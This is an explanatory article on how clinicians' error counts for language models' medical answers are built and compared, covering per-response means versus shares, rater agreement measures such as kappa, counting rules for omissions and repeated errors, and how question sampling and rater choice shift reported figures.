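# Counting medical errors per response in evaluations of language models: what averages over clinicians can and cannot support

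## What a figure such as 0.3 errors per response is made of

An error rate for medical answers is an average of human judgements. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text of its own, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Clinicians read the model's answers to medical questions and mark whatever they consider wrong or missing, and researchers divide the number of marks by the number of readings. Each reading gives a whole number of marks, so a result of 0.3 errors per response does not describe any single answer. Very different sets of counts can produce the same average.

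Hospital researchers and AI companies now publish figures of this kind. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports that reviewers in San Francisco counted 2.91 errors per hospital discharge summary written by a model and 1.82 per summary written by a physician. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a 71% fall in the share of health responses with a factuality issue flagged by automated monitors, not clinicians. Anyone who compiles or relies on such a figure needs to know whether it justifies saying, for instance, that a model gets three answers in ten wrong or that it errs less often than a physician.

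### Why clinicians read the answers

Many tests of medical knowledge in language models use multiple-choice examination questions, which a computer can score without human readers. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 3,076 such questions to fourteen models. The best models correctly answered 94.7% of the questions from the United States licensing examination, compared with 87% for human experts.

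The examination score depends heavily on the list of answer choices. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked 2,576 of the questions again without the choices, average accuracy over twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built specially for medicine lost the most. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a similar drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, when seven models had to name a diagnosis unaided. Some of the loss may come from the questions, because one that asks for the most likely of four diagnoses can have several defensible answers once the four are removed. Even so, a high examination score is weak evidence of what a model will write for patients and doctors, who do not usually give it options.

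Free-text answers are also hard to mark against an answer key, because a correct medical answer can take many forms. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore could not match strings of letters, and used another language model to compare each answer with the recorded one. An independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. That method still needs a recorded answer, usually a single diagnosis or drug. There is no such answer when a person asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside a blood pressure tablet, and a good reply could be two sentences long or ten. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, also note that one open answer can mix correct and incorrect content. For example, a reply may give the right dose but fail to mention the patients for whom that dose is dangerous.

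So somebody with medical training has to read the response. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's health answers, and found that most panels had five members or fewer. Many of the studies asked for a rating on a five-point scale. Counting errors takes more work, but the result is easier to check than a rating such as 4 out of 5, because each mark points to a particular statement or gap that a second clinician can look up and dispute.

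### The table behind the average

In a simple example, three clinicians, A, B and C, rate ten responses from one model, each to a different question. Every rater reads every response without seeing the others' work. A mark is one rater's statement that one error is present in one response. The raw data form a table with one row per response and one column per rater.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | All marks |
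|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 to 10, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Mean per response | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

In response 1, all three raters marked the same wrong dose. In response 4, A and B marked the same error and C marked nothing. Only one rater made each of the other four marks, and C made three of them.

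The mean errors per response is the sum of all marks divided by the number of readings, that is, responses times raters. If x<sub>ij</sub> is the number of marks that rater j makes in response i, with n responses and r raters, then

mean errors per response = (sum of all x<sub>ij</sub>) / (n × r) = 9 / (10 × 3) = 0.30.

Here the three raters' own averages, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, also average to 0.30 because each rater read the same number of responses. If C had stopped after response 5, C's four marks would cover five readings, giving C an average of 0.8. The mean of the three raters' averages would then be 0.43, while dividing all nine marks by the 25 readings would give 0.36. If a publication omits how many responses each rater read, readers can't tell which of these two averages it reports.

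The reported figure also depends on which clinicians the researchers hire. For the same ten responses, they would have reported 0.2 errors per response if they had hired only B, and 0.4 if they had hired only C.

Real studies have this layout with more rows. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a senior physician's ward round record for each of 256 patients treated for acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital: the original and one from each of two models. Three emergency physicians, who did not know where any record came from, noted inaccuracies, omissions and fabrications. Records averaged 2.31 errors for GPT-5.1, 2.56 for DeepSeek and 1.38 for the hospital's own physicians. Fabrications alone averaged 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, which is about the size of the figure in the example. The physicians' average was the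 highest, but chance could easily have produced these differences.

### Errors per response and responses with an error

The mean number of errors per response can be higher than the share of responses with an error, which counts a response once however many errors it contains. A mean of 0.30 therefore does not imply that 30% of responses contain an error. The two figures match for rater A, who made three marks in three different responses. Rater C made four marks but put two of them in response 3, so C's mean is 0.4 and C's share is 30%.

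For a single rater, the share of responses with an error can never exceed the mean number of errors per response, because every response in that share has at least one mark. The share can exceed the mean when raters are pooled and a response counts if any of them marked it. Responses 1 to 5 each have an error marked by at least one of the three raters, so the pooled share is half of the ten responses, although the mean is only 0.30. Researchers could correctly report either figure from this table, but "0.3 errors per response" sounds much more reassuring than "half of all responses".

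The share of responses with errors also can't be worked out from the mean. If all three raters had marked the same single error in each of three responses, the table would still hold nine marks and the mean would be 0.30, with 30% of responses affected. If all three had found the same three errors in one response and none elsewhere, the mean would still be 0.30, with 10% affected.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has enough data to calculate both an average per note and the share of notes with any problem. The study examined 356 notes drafted by software that listens to a consultation. It found omissions in 64 notes (18%), hallucinations (invented content) in 41 (11.5%), material that did not belong in the note in 33, and bias in 4. These add up to 142 findings, or 0.40 per note. But 242 notes raised no concerns, so all the findings were in the other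 114 (32%). Some notes evidently had more than one kind of problem, so adding the four percentages would count those notes more than once.

Means, unlike shares, add up across types of error. In the poisoning study, GPT-5.1's 0.62 inaccuracies, 1.45 omissions and 0.24 fabrications per record sum to its total of 2.31. The mean is therefore more useful for breaking errors down by type and for estimating how much a reviewer would have to correct. The share is more useful to a patient who asks one question and gets one answer.

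### How far the raters agree

Neither figure shows whether the raters marked the same things. The simplest measure of that is percentage agreement, which reduces each cell of the table to whether the rater marked any error in that response, yes or no, and gives the share of responses on which two raters match. A and B differ only on response 2, so they agree on nine of ten, or 90%. A and C differ on responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, so they agree on 60%.

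Sixty per cent may look tolerable, but two raters who marked responses at random would also agree fairly often, mainly by both leaving a response unmarked. Kappa, the usual correction for this, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the version usually meant by "kappa", calculates chance agreement by assuming that each rater marks responses at random but at their own overall rate. A marked an error in 30% of the responses and B in 20%, so by chance both would mark 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of them and both would pass 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, which makes chance agreement 62%. A and B actually agreed on 90%, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.74. A and C each marked an error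 in 30%, so their chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. They actually agreed on 60%, so their kappa is (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.05.

| Raters | Both marked an error | Only one did | Neither did | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| A and C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

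A and C each find an error in 30% of responses, but they agree on which ones barely more often than chance would predict. So similar averages from two clinicians are not evidence that they found the same errors.

With only ten responses, a single mark can change kappa considerably. If C had also marked the error in response 4, kappa for A and C would have been 0.35 instead of 0.05. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined, and Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) set out three common definitions in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. The crudest assumes that each rater is equally likely to mark an error or not, and it would give A and C a kappa of 0.20. For panels of more than two raters, the usual practice is to average over all pairs, which gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.33 in the example.

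Percentage agreement makes raters look especially consistent when errors are rare because, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, most of the agreement is then on the common verdict. If we add to the ten responses another 90 that are faultless and that nobody marks, A and C agree on 96 responses out of 100, and even their kappa rises to 0.31. Yet they still agree on only one of the five responses in which either saw an error. The proportion of positive agreement avoids this problem by counting only positive verdicts. It is twice the number of responses that both raters marked, divided by the sum of the numbers that each marked: 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33, before and after the addition.

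The same distortion appears when most answers are wrong. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians judge five models' answers to the same 200 German questions as correct or incorrect. Averaged over all 45 pairs of physicians, agreement was 84.1% and kappa 0.612. Physicians agreed more often on the answers of Gemma 3 4B, which was right only 13.6% of the time, than on those of the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1% against 82.9%), but kappa was lower (0.618 against 0.656). The questions were fill-in-the-blank with short answers, and the physicians had a reference answer in front of them. They would probably agree less if they had to find and count errors in a long reply without a reference answer.

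A published agreement figure may also measure agreement on something other than errors. Zhu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.839 for the total quality scores that their three physicians gave on five-point scales. This is high (like kappa, the measure is 1 when raters agree perfectly), but physicians can agree closely on quality scores without agreeing on which errors a record contains.

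Kappa for "any error" is a coarse measure. It ignores whether two raters who both marked a response had the same error in mind, and it counts C's two marks in response 3 as a single yes. Low agreement also does not show which rater is right. The three marks that only C made, in responses 3 and 5, account for a third of the 0.30. C may have caught errors that A and B missed, or may have marked things that are not errors, and no calculation from the table can determine which without a rule for what counts as an error.

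## Deciding what counts as one error

Clinicians who mark errors without written rules produce counts that are hard to compare. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice in Indonesian, three experts reviewed a sample of 50 answers with no list of error types. One wrote 36 notes about errors, and the others wrote 9 and 8. The notes were optional, so some of the gap may reflect differences in effort. The experts also remarked on repetitive and garbled text but gave it high scores because they did not regard it as a clinical error.

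Before anyone reads a response, the researchers have to write down what the raters will compare it with, which kinds of fault count as errors, how much variation in medical practice to accept, and how to count faults that repeat or overlap.

### What the raters compare an answer with

Raters usually check a summary or a consultation note against the record or recording that the model worked from. A reply to a patient's question has no such source, so raters compare it with a clinical guideline, the consensus of an expert panel, or their own idea of the right answer.

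Even with a source record, which seems the firmest of these standards, the rules have to say how far a note may go beyond it. Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, and the model's note lists a likely peptic ulcer that the doctor never mentioned. A strict rater would call the ulcer invented, while a lenient one would call it a reasonable inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on notes from 100 consultations, using an LLM judge (a language model that looks for errors in place of a clinician). When told to flag anything that nobody had said explicitly, the judge found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. When allowed to accept paraphrase and reasonable inference, and given medical reference material, it found 9.1%. Human annotators found 10.4%. The researchers work for a medical software vendor,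 which benefits from the lenient rule, but the human figure supports that rule.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found an even larger effect when they audited 565 notes from three commercial products. AI models proposed possible errors, which other AI reviewers then accepted or rejected. For 1,295 of these candidates, the team changed only the reviewer's instructions. A reviewer told to reject any candidate it could defensibly reject upheld 9.3%, and the same reviewer with a lenient instruction upheld 79.0%. Clinicians might not shift as far as AI models, but a publication that omits its instructions to raters leaves out something that can change the result severalfold.

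A clinician's note of the same consultation is a poor substitute for the recording. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. A rater who treated such a note as the right answer would sometimes mark the model's correct statements as errors.

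When the rules don't cover a case, raters use their own judgement, even if they have a recording to check. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor's note which recorded that a diabetic patient did not check blood sugar at home. The patient had not said so, and two of the five raters marked the statement as wrong. The study's lead clinician considered it a legitimate inference and found no errors in the note.

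### Types of error

Most schemes separate errors of commission (stating or advising something wrong) from errors of omission (leaving out something the answer needed), then divide commission further. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used three types of error. An inaccuracy contradicts the original note. A hallucination adds information for which the note contains no correct value. An omission leaves out something in the note that the reviewer considers relevant.

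The team sampled 100 adult emergency visits in San Francisco and had two OpenAI models, both since superseded, summarise the doctor's note from each visit. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary section by section. They settled disagreements by consensus and consulted a senior physician when they could not agree.

| Share of 100 summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
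| An inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| A hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| An omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any type | 33% | 10% |

The published breakdown of GPT-4's errors lists 10 inaccuracies, 48 hallucinations and 64 omissions, which makes 122 errors, or 1.22 per summary. If Williams and colleagues had counted only inaccuracies, the figure would have been 0.10.

Advice to patients needs different error types. A reply can recommend the wrong treatment, an error of commission, or fail to send a patient to a doctor, an error of omission even if the rest of the reply is accurate. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, developed a much longer list for model-drafted replies to patients' messages at Stanford. Physicians and researchers wrote an initial list. A language model applied it to 1,000 messages and proposed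 additions, and a physician then reorganised the result into 5 domains, 24 subdomains and 59 error codes. The codes include missed escalation of care and missing safety-net instructions. They also include lack of empathy and messages that are too short, which many other studies would not count as errors.

The team then tested the list on 100 drafts. A physician and two LLM judges reviewed each draft. One judge was given the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. The other was also given up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians had sent.

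| Drafts with | Physicians | Judge without past replies | Judge with past replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| A clinical reasoning error | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| A communication error | 16 | 37 | 32 |

The physicians flagged more drafts overall, but the judges found communication errors in at least twice as many drafts as the physicians did. Chen and colleagues report that the judges often called clear instructions ambiguous and missed breaches of local clinic procedures, some of which staff know but have not written down.

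The team drew half of the 100 drafts from those that an LLM judge had flagged and half from those it had not, so the 57% is not an estimate of how often such drafts contain errors. In the full set of 1,570 drafts, the two judges flagged only 350 and 307, or about 22% and 20%.

### Where acceptable variation ends

Two competent doctors can treat the same patient differently, so a difference from the expected answer is not always an error. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians independently rated the appropriateness of every action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher is an error of omission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, so a model can recommend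 them or leave them out without error. The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent, such as two suitable antibiotics, so that a model need not recommend both.

Another approach is to judge an error by its effect on patient care. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) classed an error as clinically significant only if a clinician relying on the answer would be expected to manage the patient differently. A haematologist sorted the 115 answers that differed from an expert consensus, and could also classify a difference as acceptable or as a mistake in the consensus. Of 469 answers, 33 (7.0%) had a significant error, whereas counting every difference would have given 25%. Only one person sorted the answers, so nobody knows how often a second haematologist would have agreed.

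Williams and colleagues used a rule that counted some acceptable content as errors. GPT-4 often added follow-up instructions that suited the patient but did not appear in the doctor's note, and the protocol required reviewers to mark these as hallucinations. Another fifteen hallucinations were guesses at words that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect privacy, which would not be missing if a doctor used the model on an intact record. When the team excluded both kinds, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

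Which version is right depends on the intended use. A hospital that wants a faithful record of what the doctor said should count an invented follow-up appointment as an error, but a hospital that wants safe discharge advice might welcome an added standard warning. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results. Williams and colleagues did this, and reported the 47% as a later analysis alongside the original figure.

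### One error or several

Raters who agree on everything that is wrong with a response can still give it different counts. Suppose someone writes that one calf has become swollen, hot and painful after a long flight. These symptoms could mean a blood clot, which needs assessment the same day. The model replies that the person has a muscle strain. It recommends massaging the calf in its opening paragraph, in a list of steps and again in its closing summary, although massage is wrong advice while a clot is possible. Leaving omissions aside, the response scores 4, 2 or 1 depending on how the written rule defines one error.

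| Written rule | What the rater counts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Count every wrong statement | The strain once and the massage three times | 4 |
| Count each different error once | The strain and the massage | 2 |
| Count together whatever one correction would fix | The strain, with the massage that follows from it | 1 |

If this is one of ten responses and the other nine have no errors, the mean number of errors per response is 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the counting rule. The share of responses with an error is 10% under all three.

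The first rule counts a wrong dose stated three times as three errors. That suits a researcher who wants to know how much text an editor would have to change, but it penalises a model for summarising its own advice. The second rule counts the dose once, and counts a wrong diagnosis and the wrong treatment based on it as two errors. It is probably the best default, because the treatment can do harm that the diagnosis alone would not. The third rule counts the diagnosis and treatment as one error, so the rater must decide whether the treatment followed from the diagnosis, and two raters may well disagree about that.

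Medical documents repeat facts often enough for the choice to matter. In the notes that Fox and colleagues corrected for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Their audit of the three commercial products produced 618 findings, or 1.09 per note, but several AI searches could report the same error, and the team did not merge the reports. When an AI model grouped the findings that one correction would resolve, about 265 distinct errors remained, or 0.47 per note. Grouping findings with similar descriptions instead left between 352 and 529, or 0.62 to 0.94 per note. The share of notes with an error stayed at 31.3% throughout, so Fox and colleagues chose it as their main result.

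Counting rules can also split a single mistake into two errors. In the worked examples that Moramarco and colleagues gave their raters, a note that recorded sixteen bowel movements a day instead of six had one error, because changing the number would correct it. A note that said there was no blood in the stool, when the patient had seen streaks of fresh blood on wiping, had two errors, an incorrect statement and an omission. Adding that study's incorrect statements to its omissions therefore counts some mistakes twice.

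The level of detail in a list of error types has a similar effect. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting errors in clinical documents, allows several error types in one sentence, so a sentence with a wrong drug and a wrong date can count as one faulty sentence or as two errors. In the patient-message study, this effect is large enough to reverse the result.

| Counted in the same 100 drafts | Physicians | Judge without past replies | Judge with past replies |
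|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| Domains | 73 | 90 | 79 |
| Subdomains | 94 | 122 | 113 |
| Error codes | 102 | 132 | 134 |

The physicians found errors in more drafts than either judge did, but the judges attached more error codes to each draft they flagged. The physicians therefore averaged fewer codes per draft, 1.02 against 1.32 and 1.34 for the judges. The judges also often chose different codes. One judge's full set of codes matched the physician's in only 33 of the 100 drafts and the other's in 50, including drafts in which neither judge nor physician found anything.

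### Why omissions have no upper limit

The number of statements in a response limits how many errors of fact it can contain, but a rater can count any number of omissions. The reply about the swollen calf did not tell the person to see a doctor that day, list the warning signs of a clot in the lungs, ask about previous clots, or ask about medicines that raise the risk. A rater who expects a short reply to an anxious traveller might mark one of these omissions, and a rater who expects a full consultation might mark all four and add others.

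Moramarco and colleagues found this when five general practitioners checked notes from 57 mock consultations while listening to the recordings. The doctors' agreement on the number of incorrect statements was 0.541 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa. Agreement on omissions was 0.374 overall and slightly below zero for one pair of raters. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to style, since some doctors document thoroughly and others record only the most important facts. The two reviewers in the emergency department study also initially agreed least often about omissions.

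One remedy is a fixed list of what the response should contain. In *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), a clinician wrote down every fact in a consultation and marked how important each one was. Other clinicians then recorded whether each fact was present in a model's note. Their agreement was 0.969 on the number of omissions and 0.739 on which facts were missing. The first figure is only loosely comparable with the earlier 0.374, because the consultations and the number of raters differed.

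Using a list shifts part of the disagreement to what goes on it. When two clinicians wrote lists for the same ten consultations, 93.7% of the first clinician's items were also in the second's, but only 78.3% of the second's were in the first's, because the second clinician had included more. Whoever writes the list sets the maximum number of omissions, and everyone who uses it will agree closely on a count that another person's list would have changed. Writing a list is also slow, taking about an hour for a ten-minute consultation, which produced 56 items on average.

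Lists of recommended actions can set a high standard in the same way. In the study by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Many involved counselling and follow-up, which the researchers concede models and general physicians may not treat as part of their task. Their automated grader also often scored an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it.

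These choices help explain why publications disagree about how common omissions are. Fox and colleagues cite audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their own audit. Omissions can be very rare when the required content is short and fixed. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports on software that recorded patients' medication histories as 2,160 separate data points, such as a drug's name or strength. The software got 46 wrong, and 10 of those errors were omissions.

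### Errors per response, per sentence and per claim

After deciding what to count, researchers have to choose what to divide the count by, which matters most when answers differ in length. Suppose two models answer the same question, and raters have a list of ten points that a complete answer should cover.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 8 | 24 |
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
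| Wrong claims | 1 | 2 |
| Required points left out | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong claims per response | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong claims per 100 sentences | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Wrong claims per 100 claims | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong claims and omissions per response | 5 | 3 |

The long answer gives its reader two wrong claims instead of one, yet it looks better when errors are counted per sentence or per claim. A model could lower its rate per sentence by adding harmless filler. Filler that asserts nothing would not lower its rate per claim, but true, irrelevant claims would. Raters also have to agree on where one claim ends, since "headache for one day" could be one claim or two. The long answer has fewer omissions here, but longer answers are not always more complete. In the emergency department study, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries had a median length of 370 words and GPT-4's had 235, yet slightly more of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries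 omitted something.

Omissions need a separate denominator because an omitted fact does not appear in any sentence of the answer. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) separates omissions from invented content. Raters get one row for each sentence of a note, where they mark invented content, and one row for each fact of the case, where they mark whether it is missing.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also used two denominators. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures, each producing notes for 25 mock consultations, mostly with GPT-4. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician resolved their differences. A note sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a transcript sentence counted as an omission if it was clinically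 relevant and missing from the note.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Mean per note (450 notes) | 0.42 | 3.8 |

Omissions are nine times as common as hallucinations per note, but the two percentages make them look only a little more than twice as common. Omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcript and hallucinations by the number in the note, and a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note. The averages also combine experiments with very different results. One procedure, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while one of the best produced 3.

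Asgari and colleagues compare their results with those of Moramarco and colleagues, who found that notes generated by small summarisation models from 2022 averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, while notes written by doctors averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best experiments had fewer errors than human notes, citing 10 major omissions in 25 notes for one experiment and none for another. However, they count an omission as major only if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, whereas the doctors' average of 3.9 includes omissions of any importance. With minor omissions included, the two experiments averaged 3.4 and 2.2 omissions per note, which is still below 3.9 but much closer to it. The units also differ, because Moramarco and colleagues counted each missing piece of information, while Asgari and colleagues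 counted each transcript sentence not reflected in the note.

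## Choosing the responses and having clinicians mark them

The average error count per response depends not only on the written rules for counting errors but also on which questions the researchers ask, how they obtain the answers and who marks them.

### Sampling the questions

An average error rate applies to the kind of question it came from. If researchers draw 200 questions at random from the messages that patients sent to a clinic last year, the average estimates how often the model errs on that clinic's messages. If they write 200 difficult questions themselves, the average doesn't show how the model would do on those messages.

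Developers have good reason to use difficult questions, because a strong model makes so few errors on easy ones that it is hard to tell a better version from a worse one. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, is deliberately hard. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and scores responses against criteria that physicians wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

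Over-representing hard conversations in a test set can raise a model's average error count well above its average in ordinary use. Suppose one ordinary conversation in ten is hard, and a model averages 1.0 error per response on hard conversations and 0.1 on the rest. Its mean in ordinary use is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In a test set where hard conversations have 3.5 times their ordinary share, they make up 35%, and the mean is 0.35 × 1.0 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.415, more than twice as high.

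Researchers who know both shares can reverse this by weighting each group's mean by its share of ordinary use. They can't do this for the red-team examples, because nobody knows how often such conversations occur in ordinary use. So even if clinicians counted the errors in every HealthBench Professional response, the average would not be the rate of errors per response in ordinary use.

According to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the company's physician advisers tried the product in 6,924 conversations during their daily work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, but the two results are compatible because both the questions and the scoring differ. The advisers' conversations were closer to ordinary use by clinicians. However, the advisers knew the answers came from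 OpenAI's product, and someone using an answer at work may check it less closely than someone assigned to find errors in it.

OpenAI had physicians review 3,500 responses from the public version of ChatGPT to what it calls representative health conversations. A representative sample could support an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, but OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it chose the conversations.

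Hospitals can sample directly from real use. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used the software for 7,545 notes over two months and assessed 356 of them, or 4.7%. With such a small fraction, how the notes are chosen matters a great deal. Physicians who are free to choose may assess the notes that annoyed them, which would raise the measured error rate, or the short ones, which would probably lower it. Choosing the notes at random avoids both biases.

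### Generating the responses

A product name alone does not identify the model that wrote the responses the raters read. ChatGPT appeared in 70 of the 71 studies that Yang and Ko reviewed, but the model behind that name changes often. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

A model's score depends on its setup as well as its version. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds a search tool for medical literature. The Decoder notes that some of this gap could come from how OpenAI built the test.

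Researchers often add instructions that ordinary users would not. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, told two models to answer patients' questions in at most 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer in their collection. This makes the answers easier to compare, but length affects the number of wrong statements and omissions. The researchers also capped the output, which cut off four answers mid-sentence, and removed those answers from the analysis. Otherwise, raters might have marked omissions that the cap had caused.

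A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers should set the number of responses per question in advance and keep every response. Regenerating an answer because it looks odd can remove errors that a user would have seen.

### Choosing and training the raters

In 51 of the 71 studies in Yang and Ko's review, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and 22 studies had only one or two raters. A specialist is more likely than a general practitioner to notice a subtle error within the specialty, but may also expect more detail.

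*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) shows how much an evaluation's results can depend on who rates the answers. It tested whether a system that retrieves facts from hospital records helps a model answer questions about patients. Three physicians independently judged the same 100 answers, half from the model alone and half from the model with the retrieval system.

| Rater | Model alone, correct | With retrieval, correct |
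|---|---|---|
| Stinard, a senior physician who designed the system | 28% | 64% |
| A second senior physician | 24% | 54% |
| A resident (a doctor still in specialist training) | 64% | 66% |

The two senior physicians saw a large improvement and the resident saw almost none. With only one resident, we can't tell whether residents in general are more lenient or just this one. But if Stinard had hired only the resident, the study would have reported that the model alone was wrong on 36% of questions instead of about 75%.

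Bologna and colleagues hired six physicians through a freelance website at $25 an hour. The physicians had 3 to 15 years of experience with patients, in general medicine, internal medicine, surgery, pathology and radiology. The questions were about primary care, so some raters worked well outside their usual field. The researchers checked credentials as far as they could, but acknowledge that some may have been out of date or false.

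The researchers prepared the raters more thoroughly than most studies do. Each rater had a codebook with definitions, criteria and worked examples, and could consult it throughout. In two pilot rounds, raters who disagreed strongly with the others had to explain why. A pilot helps only if the researchers then revise the rules and leave the pilot responses out of the final average. Training can also go too far if raters discuss each disagreement until they share one person's habits. They will then agree closely, but the average will reflect that person's judgement.

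### Blinding, source material and the record of marks

Raters should not know whether a model or a physician wrote a response, or which model it was. Researchers usually remove names, give all responses the same layout and present them in random order. Stinard randomly labelled the answers A and B, but this couldn't hide differences in style. The model without retrieval had no access to the patient's record and often declined to answer, so the system's designer, who was one of the three physicians rating the answers, could probably guess which were which. Stinard therefore based the main result on the other two physicians and counted an answer as correct only if both had passed it. By that measure, the model answered 24% of questions correctly without retrieval and 46% with it. Researchers can check blinding by asking raters to guess the author of each response and comparing their success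 with chance.

Raters also need the material the model had. Without it, they can judge only whether a response is plausible. For example, a note that gives the patient's dose as 10 mg looks correct to a rater who can't see that the patient said 5 mg.

Each mark should be a separate entry recording the response, the rater, the exact words at fault (or the missing point), the type of error, the rater's judgement of severity and a short reason. The exact words help researchers decide later whether two raters marked the same error. Raters should also have to enter a zero when they find no errors. Otherwise a blank could mean that the rater found none or never opened the response, and the researchers won't know how many readings to divide by.

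### Marking whole answers or single sentences

A rater can read a whole response and then list its errors, or judge each sentence before reading the next. Bologna and colleagues compared the two methods. They took 100 questions that real patients had sent to an online clinic and collected three answers to each, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three of the study's six raters read each answer.

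For whole-answer marking, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance to the question, and communication of risks. For sentence marking, they scored up to six randomly chosen sentences in the same way, with the rest of the answer in view. The researchers shuffled the questions so that fatigue would not always affect the same ones, and alternated between the two methods. The agreement figures in the table are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every verdict is equally likely by chance. The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

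| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Raters who marked individual sentences judged almost everything correct, and the three sets of answers scored 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1. This makes their much higher agreement on correctness, a Randolph's kappa of 0.90, hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no verdict, that kappa means agreement on 95% of the material. Two raters who each passed 97% of it at random would agree on about 94%, so the high kappa is compatible with raters who seldom found the same error.

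The method also changed which answers came out best.

| Author of the answers | Correctness, whole answers | Correctness, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Physicians | 0.78 | 0.99 |

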